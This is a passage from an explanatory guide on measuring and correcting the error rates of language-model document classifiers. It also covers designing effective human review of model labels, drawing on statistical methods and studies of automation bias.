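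λ determines how much weight the model's labels get, and its best value in the example is about 0.3. Suppose the model flags 16% of the sample but 14% of the rest. The sample probably contains a slightly higher share of documents that meet the criterion than the rest does, so the estimate falls by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points. If the model's labels were useless, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels.

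*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of each method. The formulas give the following margins around the true 5% in the example with 500 random human labels.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±3.4 |
| PPI | ±2.7 |
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | ±1.7 |

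Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone, and it helps about as much as having 660 labels instead of 500. That gain is worth having when the model has already labelled every document, but it is far too small to replace human labels.

The gain can also disappear when the model is weak. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes with 41 to 49 human labels at a time. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan and Gladen's formula and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the standard formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the models seem to have added nothing. The models labelled these votes poorly, with a combined sensitivity and specificity of 1.14 to 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing and 2 is perfect. Using their labels without correction was even worse, because in several comparisons the interval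 never contained the true value.

Using the model's probability for every label, instead of only the most probable label, may help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can affect how precise the combined estimate is. An office can also work out in advance how many human labels it needs, using the formulas and software in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The paper warns that treating predictions as if they were human labels makes a study's statistical power look higher than it is.

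Design-based supervised learning (DSL), the method that Egami and colleagues propose, extends the idea to comparisons between groups, such as whether small clinics buy less patient care than hospitals. It first trains a simple model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information about the document. For each document that people have labelled, it then adjusts the prediction:

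adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

In the example, about 32% of flagged documents meet the criterion, so the prediction for a flagged document might be 0.32. If people labelled a random 5% of all documents and found that this one meets the criterion, its adjusted value would be 0.32 + 0.68 / 0.05, or 13.92. If they found that it does not, the value would be −6.08. Neither value is meaningful as a label for one contract, but over many contracts the large positive and negative values cancel out the average error in the predictions, so the totals and comparisons are right.

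Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate, but its uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation had a bias of 9 points, and its 95% interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, DSL's interval contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points with DSL and 5.0 points with the human labels alone. On a hate speech dataset, where the model was only 36% accurate, the typical error was 3.6 points with DSL and 3.7 points with the human labels alone.

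In a test on US congressional bills, DSL reduced the typical error by 14% compared with human labels alone when GPT-3 received no examples, and by 31% when it received five. GPT-3 is an old model, and the gain should grow as models improve. But even highly accurate labels can need correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) cites a similar result by Maranca and colleagues for images, where DSL needed only a few hundred human labels to correct the intervals.

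Correction can also make real differences much easier to miss. Baumann and colleagues report that DSL and a similar method brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This is probably because the corrected intervals account for the uncertainty that comes from having few human labels. A researcher with 100 human labels may get a valid interval that is too wide to detect a real difference between hospitals and clinics.

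Egami and colleagues also list as limitations that DSL depends on accurate human labels and on having the whole collection available when the coders' sample is drawn. They say the method is unsuitable for anyone who needs a correct label for each document.

### When to measure again

Testing a new model version or a reworded prompt does not require new human labels. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the new model can run on the documents that people have already labelled. The office should repeat this test before each large batch, in case the provider has updated the model.

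The labelled documents gradually lose their value as a test, though, because each time the office uses them to choose between prompts or models, it favours whichever does best on those particular documents. It then needs a new sample for the final score. If the office changes the criterion, for instance by deciding that interpreters no longer count, the coders also have to revise the reference labels.

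Each new kind of document needs its own human labels, because the same model can have very different error rates on different kinds. Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade biology answers written by two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Mistral Large was reasonably good at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them (sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38, where guessing gives 1), but barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers (1.09).

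Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral's uncorrected marks showed it about 13 points behind. When Fiedler corrected the marks using Rogan and Gladen's formula with the same error rates for both models, the result got much worse, and Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind. An office could make the same mistake by using error rates measured on hospital contracts to correct the count for small clinics.

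Labelling more of the wrong documents would not prevent this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about a corrected difference whose interval ran from about −15 to +20 points. More labels would have narrowed the interval, but the result would still have depended on error rates from one set of texts applying to another.

Even if the error rates stay the same, a change in prevalence can make some methods' estimates wrong. Suppose the office measured its model last year, when 20% of contracts met the criterion and the model flagged 26%, 6 points too many. If prevalence is now 5%, the model flags 14%. PPI would subtract last year's 6 points and estimate 8%. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the correct 5%, because its correction uses only sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, but its advantage depends on those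 two rates staying the same, which only new human labels can confirm.

Between tests, the office can watch the share of documents that the model flags. Suppose it rises from 14% to 20%. Prevalence may have risen from 5% to 12.5%, or specificity may have fallen from 90% to about 84% because a new standard clause mentions patients. The office can't tell which from the flagged share alone, so the coders would have to read some of the newly flagged documents.

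A low flagged share can be misleading too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that flagged no faults in a batch of conversations with automated transaction agents, but had caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. Rogan and Gladen's formula cannot recover the true rate when there are no flags to correct. To find out what the model missed, people have to read a sample of the unflagged documents.

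## Choosing which documents people must read

The office can use an error rate to estimate how many documents the model will mislabel, but not to identify which ones. A person has to read documents to find the mistakes, and reading them all would use up the time the model was supposed to save. The office therefore has to decide which documents a person checks before anyone acts on the label.

### What each choice catches

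People can read every document, only the flagged ones, only those the model seems unsure about, or a random share. The table applies each choice to the earlier 10,000 documents, counting 30 minutes of reading per document. The model wrongly flagged 950 of them and missed 50.

| People read | Documents | Hours | Wrong flags caught | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 5,000 | 950 | 50 |
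| Flagged documents | 1,400 | 700 | 950 | 0 |
| The least certain 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | about 475 | about 25 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 500 | about 95 | about 5 |

Reading the flagged documents makes the most sense when a flag leads to something drastic, such as a cancelled contract. Reviewers can catch every wrong flag in 700 hours, but they won't find the 50 misses because they don't read unflagged documents.

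The row for uncertain documents assumes a signal about as good as the best in recent tests. Even with that signal, review misses half the errors, because the model made them with high confidence. Reviewing a random share of documents is an inefficient way to correct errors, but it can find mistakes that no signal flags and lets reviewers estimate roughly how many remain.

An office can also combine these choices. Reading all the flagged documents and the least certain fifth of the others would take 1,560 hours and catch all the wrong flags and slightly more than half the misses. For aid interviews, Marston and colleagues instead recommend focusing human oversight on the categories where a wrong label would do the most damage.

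### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a flagged document really meets the criterion. Acting on the flag without reading the document does harm only if the flag is wrong, so the average harm is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong flag. A review costs the same whatever it finds. If the reviewer is always right, acting without a review is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong flag < cost of a review

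For an unflagged document, the possible mistake is a miss, so the office should leave it unread only when

p × cost of a miss < cost of a review

Suppose wrongly cancelling a contract does $100,000 of harm and a review costs $200. The first rule then requires 1 − p to be below 200 / 100,000, so the office must be more than 99.8% sure a flag is correct before acting on it without a review. If a miss also costs $100,000, p must be below 0.2% before the office can skip reviewing an unflagged document.

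Real reviewers make mistakes too, which makes a review less useful. If they caught only 80% of wrong flags, the required confidence would fall slightly, to 99.75%.

In the example, only 32% of flagged documents meet the criterion, so acting on a flag without reading the document would do about $68,000 of harm on average. Reading all 1,400 flagged documents costs $280,000 and prevents $95 million of harm. Reading them would still be worth the cost if acting on a wrong flag did only $300 of harm.

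The decision is closer for the unflagged documents. About 0.58% of them are misses, which at $100,000 each is an average harm of $581 per document. That is more than the $200 cost of a review, so people should read these too, and the model saves no reading. If a miss costs less than about $34,400, reading all the unflagged documents costs more than the harm it prevents.

A threshold of 99.8% is also very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.2% of a group of flags are wrong, people would have to check about 1,500 of them and find no errors. The model flagged only 1,400 documents. For harms this large, an office with one batch of contracts cannot realistically justify skipping the review.

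### Asking the model how sure it is

When the harm is smaller, having people read only some of the documents is worthwhile, but only if the office can tell which ones they should read. Cook and Song (2026) compared several signals for making this choice in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*. They used open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and mostly short texts, such as customers' messages to a bank.

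They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the signal is no better than chance, and 1 means it separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly.

| Signal | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | read the probability the model computed for each label | 0.74–0.77 |
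| Self-check | ask the model whether its label is true, and read the probability of "True" | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | ask for a percentage or a phrase such as "very confident" | 0.59–0.66 |
| Repeated runs | count how often the same label comes back in ten runs | 0.57 |

We can estimate how many errors reviewers would catch at these scores by assuming that confidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right labels and one for wrong ones. If 10% of labels are wrong, reviewers who read the 20% of documents with the lowest confidence would catch about half the errors at an AUROC of 0.75, about a third at 0.62 and 27% at 0.57. If they read a random 20% instead, they would catch 20% of the errors.

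The best signals require access to the model's probabilities, which a person typing into a chatbot can't see. That person has to rely on the model's stated confidence, which varies in quality. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a much better result for stated confidence, an AUROC of 0.74, which is close to the 0.76 it reports for token probabilities. But it tested question answering, where a model is often unsure because it lacks a fact. Cook and Song point out that in classification, the doubt is more likely to come from an ambiguous task.

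A model's confidence can be well calibrated without helping anyone choose which documents to read. Confidence is calibrated if labels given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model that gave every label 72% confidence and was right 72% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong labels. In Cook and Song's tests, phrases such as "slightly confident" were better calibrated than percentages but separated right from wrong labels less well.

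Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. The office can group its labelled documents by the model's confidence, calculate the share the model got right in each group, and use that share as p in the cost rule. No such adjustment can help if the model gives right and wrong labels the same confidence.

The confidence a model states is often too coarse for a strict threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two models for the probability that an email was malicious, using a collection of nearly 40,000 emails. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. GPT-4o's two highest values were 0.99 and 1.0, so it gave no value between them that could be used to set a threshold of 99.8%.

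Even an imperfect measure of uncertainty can change which documents are worth reading. Suppose a miss costs $20,000 and a review costs $200. The average unflagged document then carries an expected harm of $116, too little to justify a review. But if the measure has an AUROC of 0.75, the least certain fifth of the unflagged documents would contain about 27 of the 50 misses, or $314 of expected harm per document. The rest would average $67, so only the least certain fifth is worth reading.

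Software can also choose the thresholds. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends the easiest items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the most uncertain to people. It uses a labelled sample to set the thresholds so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. On a set of maths problems, this cost 78.5% less than having people label everything and kept errors below 5%. The method treats human labels as correct and was not tested on classifying long documents. An average error rate of 5% would also be far too high for the contracts, because at $100,000 per error it would cause an average of $5,000 of harm per document.

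### Repeated runs and second opinions

A model that gives a document the same label on every run may be repeating the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), students on a graduate course asked several models difficult science questions, repeating each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on 77% of the questions. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, only slightly better than its 52% error rate on all the questions.

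The questions were much harder than most classifications, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. But in a small follow-up that ran each question ten times on newer models, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's consistent answers were still wrong, as were 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same in every order for only 56% of questions. Reordering the labels or rewording the criterion is therefore a better test of stability than rerunning the same prompt. A person should read any document whose label changes in such a test.

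Using a second model seems more promising, but it helps much less if both models mislabel the same documents. Suppose each model mislabels 10% of the 10,000 documents, and people read only those the models label differently. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.6.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents people read | 1,800 | 720 |
| First model's errors among them | 900 | 360 |
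| Errors both models make, which nobody reads | 100 | 640 |
| Error rate where the models agree | 1.2% | 6.9% |

In both cases, the first model mislabeled half the documents people read, so it is worthwhile to have people read the documents on which the models disagree. But agreement between the models is much weaker evidence that a label is correct when their errors are correlated.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers results from over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A yes-or-no criterion has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong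 always agree.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating by a person makes both models look wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting, with 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

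Models can make the same errors because they learned from similar text or have a similar design. In document classification, they also receive the same criterion and text. If a summary leaves out the interpreters' clause, ten models reading it will probably all answer "no".

A majority vote does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model had the right answer in about nine in ten of the majority's mistakes. Sending every split vote to a person would have caught those mistakes, though with 15 models of mixed quality, that might have meant reviewing most of the questions.

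Disagreement between models is also a sign that the criterion is unclear. In the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts that all three human readers had labelled alike, and about 24% of the time on texts that the readers had labelled differently. The researchers propose sending texts on which models disagree to people and using them to improve the codebook.

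The cost rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. That assumption has no clear meaning for texts that careful readers still disagree about, so clarifying the criterion is better than reviewing those texts one by one.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold that keeps a chosen kind of error below a chosen rate, whatever model produced the scores. Bista and colleagues use it to limit false positives. Applied to contracts, the method starts with n documents that people have confirmed do not meet the criterion. The model scores each of them, and a new document then gets the value

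(1 + number of the n documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 999 confirmed documents, a new contract gets a value of 0.01 if nine of them score at least as high. If the office flags only contracts with a value of 0.01 or less, it will flag on average at most 1% of contracts that do not meet the criterion. This works because such a contract is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking if it comes from the same mix of documents as the other 999, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

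Conformal prediction kept false positives on the emails within the target but lowered sensitivity, because it chooses a safer threshold without making the model better at telling documents apart. The target was to flag no more than 1% of legitimate emails. With a threshold chosen in the usual way, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0%. Conformal prediction reduced this to 0.8%, but sensitivity fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell further, from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the model produced only a few distinct scores, which left no threshold closer to the target. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and raised GPT-4o's sensitivity to 73.2%.

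Its guarantee also concerns specificity, while the cost rule depends on precision. At a 1% limit, the model could wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 documents that don't meet the criterion. Even if it still found 450 of the 500 that do, precision would be only 83%. Precision of 99.8% would allow less than one wrong flag in the whole collection. Since the lowest possible value is 1 / (n + 1), the office would need more than 10,500 confirmed documents to set a limit that strict, and the collection has only 10,000.

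The more common form of the method gives each document a set of possible labels. The standard procedure, which *SAFER* (2025) describes, takes the probability the model gave to the right label for each document in a labelled sample, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach. If the cut-off is 0.3, a new document's set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A contract with 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" gets only "yes", but one with 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" gets both labels, so a person reads it.

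The set will contain the right label for at least 90% of documents on average, but the labels nobody reviews may be right less often. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so every failure is among the other documents. If 40% of documents get both labels and the method fails on 10% of all documents, about 17% of the labels nobody reviews are wrong.

A program can also meet a guarantee about the average while failing on every document that matters. In the 10,000-document example, the program that flags nothing would satisfy a 95% guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes how to fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each label, using documents that people gave that label. But the method may still fail far more often on small clinics' contracts than on hospitals'. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional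 predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

The guarantee can also fail when new documents differ from the labelled ones. Bista and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on emails, then used legitimate messages from one collection to limit the share of such messages it flagged to 1%. It flagged 2.1% of the legitimate messages in another collection. Errors by the coders can also affect the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) offers a correction, tested on images, but it requires knowing how often the labels are wrong.

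### Decisions to leave to the model

If a mistake costs less than a review, reviewing a document costs more than it saves, however unsure the model is. Suppose the labels only decide which folder a contract goes into, and moving a misfiled contract costs $20. Correcting the model's 1,000 errors would cost $20,000, while having people read all 10,000 contracts would cost $2 million. It would also take reviewers away from contracts where an error costs $100,000.

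A mistake does less harm if it can be undone, for example by restoring a wrongly blocked email the next morning. Bista and colleagues propose letting software block an email without human review only when the email's score is in the most suspicious range and the block is reversible. Less suspicious emails go to an analyst or straight to the inbox.

What would happen without the model also matters. If an overstretched aid organisation doesn't use unreviewed labels, often nobody will read the interviews at all, and the best models came close to experienced coders on synthetic interviews. A model's mistakes can also be easier to fix than those of a large team of readers, because the office can often correct one rule and relabel everything overnight.

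This argument depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. Suppose people notice 70% of misfiled contracts and move them for $20 each, but the other 30% stay lost and cost $1,000 each. The average mistake then costs $314, and a $200 review becomes worthwhile for any label less than about 36% likely to be right. Few labels are that doubtful, so the model can still do most of the filing. However, the 30% is a guess until people check a random sample of the filed contracts.

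The people affected also need to know about the label and have a practical way to contest it. The NEH grant cancellations were reversible in principle, but the notices omitted the DEI labels, and recipients needed a lawsuit and 13 months to get a court order reversing the cancellations.

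## Making human review an effective check

The cost calculations for human review assumed that reviewers recognise a wrong label when they see one. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that they often don't. It compares what 41 laws, bills and other policy documents require of people overseeing government algorithms with research on how people use automated advice. People often follow wrong advice, and the advice they reject is often correct. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode risk scores to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release.

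Green also thinks that requiring human review can do harm by making a bad tool seem safe and by shifting blame from the officials who chose the tool to frontline staff with little power over it. He would bar an agency from using an algorithm in important decisions until the agency had published evidence that its form of review works and had won public approval.

Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Checking documents should be easier, because a reviewer can look for a clause in the contract itself, but people also miss errors when the answer is in front of them.

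### How people check suggested labels

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as an AI suggestion, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could plant errors.

Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules on which figures counted, although those rules appeared on every screen. Guessing at random would have caught half. With ten tables and four types of error, each rate depends on very few tables, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the gap suggests that reviewers may miss many of the hard errors in document classification,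 which usually concern how a rule applies.

When a criterion is more subjective, a suggestion can change the labels people choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment that Haman cites as a warning about reference labels. In it, 410 crowdworkers used a codebook of 20 labels to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text or already highlighted on the screen.

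The majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them. This is anchoring, in which a first answer influences later judgement. It changed what a researcher would conclude from the excerpts, because uses of the label for basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. It also raised GPT-4's measured F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels had not changed.

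The suggestions did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers. Some of their changes may have been improvements, since crowdworkers often disagreed about these labels and nobody had established which labels were correct. Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts.

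Experts follow wrong AI suggestions too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

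Human review can still do more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin diseases, then let them revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

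### Whether the person or the model is better alone

Those doctors did better with the model than without it, but an office that already has the model's labels needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

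Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, presents an automated review of experiments with generative AI. The review covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone.

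These averages cover very different tasks, and the results varied widely. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The general pattern is more believable than the exact figures because the 2024 review found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

An office can compare its coders with the model on documents it has already labelled. If the coders' original labels match the settled reference labels much more often than the model's do, reviewers of similar skill should improve the results. If the model does better, a reviewer who can overturn any label may lower accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the coders, because their own labels shaped the reference. Whichever is less accurate overall may also be more accurate in a particular category.

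*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits a design in which the model searches 60 pages for clauses about patients and a person decides whether those clauses meet the criterion.

### What weak review does to wrong flags

In the 10,000-document example, the model flags 1,400 documents, and 950 of those flags are wrong. The table shows what remains after people review every flag, assuming they uphold all 450 correct ones. The rows for 31% and 82% use the lowest and highest rates for planted errors from Beck and colleagues' experiment.

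| Wrong flags that reviewers overturn | Wrong flags left | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| none | 950 | 32% |
| 31% | 656 | 41% |
| 40% | 570 | 44% |
| 82% | 171 | 72% |
| 90% | 95 | 83% |

The review takes 700 hours whether reviewers overturn 40% or 90% of the wrong flags. If each wrong cancellation does $100,000 of harm, overturning 90% instead of 40% prevents another $47.5 million of harm.

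Reviewers will also reject some correct flags. If they reject 90% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones, precision is 81%, almost as high as before. But sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, because 45 documents that meet the criterion lose their flag.

The office can detect a very weak review from the share of flags that reviewers overturn. In its labelled sample, only about 32% of flags were correct, so good reviewers should overturn most flags. Reviewers who catch 90% of the wrong flags overturn at least 61% of all flags, while those who catch 40% might overturn only 27%.

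Some of the guidance that Green examined treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. That test needs to account for the model's precision. If 98% of flags are correct, a reviewer who agrees with 98% of them may be doing the job perfectly.

### Why a fluent reason is weak evidence

A reviewer usually sees the model's reason along with its label. A reason written after the label cannot have affected it, and the model could have written an equally fluent reason for the opposite label.

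Reasoning that a model writes before the label can affect the label, but so can anything in the prompt, and the written reasoning may leave out what had an effect. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the authorship labels changed the models' choices, but the explanations they generated were about the quality of the writing.

People still find these reasons convincing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible. Green cites research in which explanations increased people's trust even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

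Changing the document is a better way to find out what the label depends on. Suppose the model flags the cleaning contract and quotes the clause about interpreters. The office can delete that clause and run the same prompt several times. If the label consistently changes to "no", it depended on the clause. If it stays "yes", either the model found other evidence or the label never depended on the clause. This test is too slow to run on every document, but it is useful for investigating a suspicious pattern of errors.

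A model's reason for its classification can still help reviewers find evidence to check. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a review of software research in which both human readers overlooked a relevant study that both models identified. The models' reasons pointed the readers to evidence they had missed, which helped because the readers could check it in the abstract. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, a 2026 study of instruction files for AI coding agents, reviewers likewise checked the evidence in the code as well as the model's reason.

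### When the reviewer sees the label

Automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the design of the review should matter. The best-supported design is to have reviewers record their own label before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI.

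Reviewers who answer before seeing the model's answer may still defer to it. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. The study had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show how many more correct answers doctors would have given up in that case. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors using AI outperformed those using conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

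Showing reviewers the model's label after they have chosen their own can alert them to something they missed. The office should keep the reviewer's labels from before and after, so that it can count how often the model's label led to a correction and how often it led the reviewer to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier researchers recommended using the second count to measure automation bias, because a person who was wrong from the start may simply have found the case hard.

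A reviewer who receives only flagged documents already knows the model's label, even if the screen hides it. The office can prevent this by mixing in unflagged documents. Adding 700 randomly chosen unflagged documents to the 1,400 flagged ones would take another 350 hours of review, and reviewers could no longer assume that every document in the queue had a flag. The 700 would contain about four of the model's 50 misses and could also serve as the sample for an elusion test. This is an inference from the design, and the extra reading may not be worth the time where errors do little harm.

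### What the reviewer reads

A quoted passage can make review much faster when that passage alone settles the criterion. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Finding a quoted clause on page 41 is easier than reading 60 pages, so a quotation should help more than a general reason, such as the Veterans Affairs tool's justifications, which are limited to 255 characters.

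But a quotation can make a wrong answer persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether the displayed sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor's judgement of the sources made a large difference.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|
| no source supported the model's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
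| at least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, the model was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors rating the sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 66% of the rest. Looking at sources is therefore useful, provided the reviewer also asks what they leave out.

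For a contract, the reviewer should see the whole clause, the definitions and a link to the full document, because a short quotation can leave out an exception.

A quotation cannot show that something is absent from a document. To confirm that a contract includes no patient care, a reviewer has to read or search all of it, including the annexes. The reviewer also has to do this to judge a contract's main purpose, because no single passage can establish it. A summary is a poor substitute in both cases because it may omit the evidence that the model missed.

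### Time and expertise

*Stuck on Suggestions* concludes from earlier studies that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no direct correlation with accuracy, but slower participants were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. More time doesn't help a reviewer who has misunderstood the classification rule.

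Reviewers still need enough time to read a long contract before they can check it. VA staff had less than 11 hours to check 1,049 contract actions. Spending half an hour on each would have taken about 48 people working without a break. An office should time a few careful readings before it sets a deadline. If it can't manage that much reading, it should classify fewer documents or use the labels for something less harmful. Ascher (2026) suggests in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that a task may be unsuitable for a language model if the agency has no practical way to tell whether the output is right.

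Expertise helped the radiologists, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. For patient-care contracts, the office needs a reviewer who knows what a ward service involves and has learned the written criterion. A nurse may recognise that an obscure device supports patients but not know that the office excludes staff training.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Showing all reviewers examples of the model's mistakes, including some where the reason it gives sounds convincing, makes more sense than choosing only sceptics. However, this remedy is untested here, and Green cites evidence that automation bias can persist after training.

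### Authority to overrule

Reviewers need the power to change the outcome. The NEH's acting chairman lacked that power when DOGE overruled him, so his review could not prevent a cancellation. The decision should wait until the review is finished, and managers should not penalise reviewers for overturning many flags when many are wrong.

Overruling the model should also take no more work than agreeing with it. Half the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, but the extra work is still a problem when accepting a wrong flag does far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

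In both cases, an office can ask the reviewer to record a label and the passage that supports it, or to note that no passage does. Paying for accuracy is less promising. In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though it was only £0.75.

### Testing reviewers and adding second readers

The office can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting documents with known wrong labels in their queue. Documents that coders have already labelled are a good source, because they include mistakes the model really made. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Somebody has to remove the planted cases before the office acts on the labels.

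The case for this practice rests on reasoning, since none of these experiments tested whether it improves document review. It would at least reveal when reviewers miss the model's errors, which checks on the model alone can't do. The Home Office, for instance, has experts check samples of its asylum summaries, but that does not measure whether caseworkers notice a faulty one.

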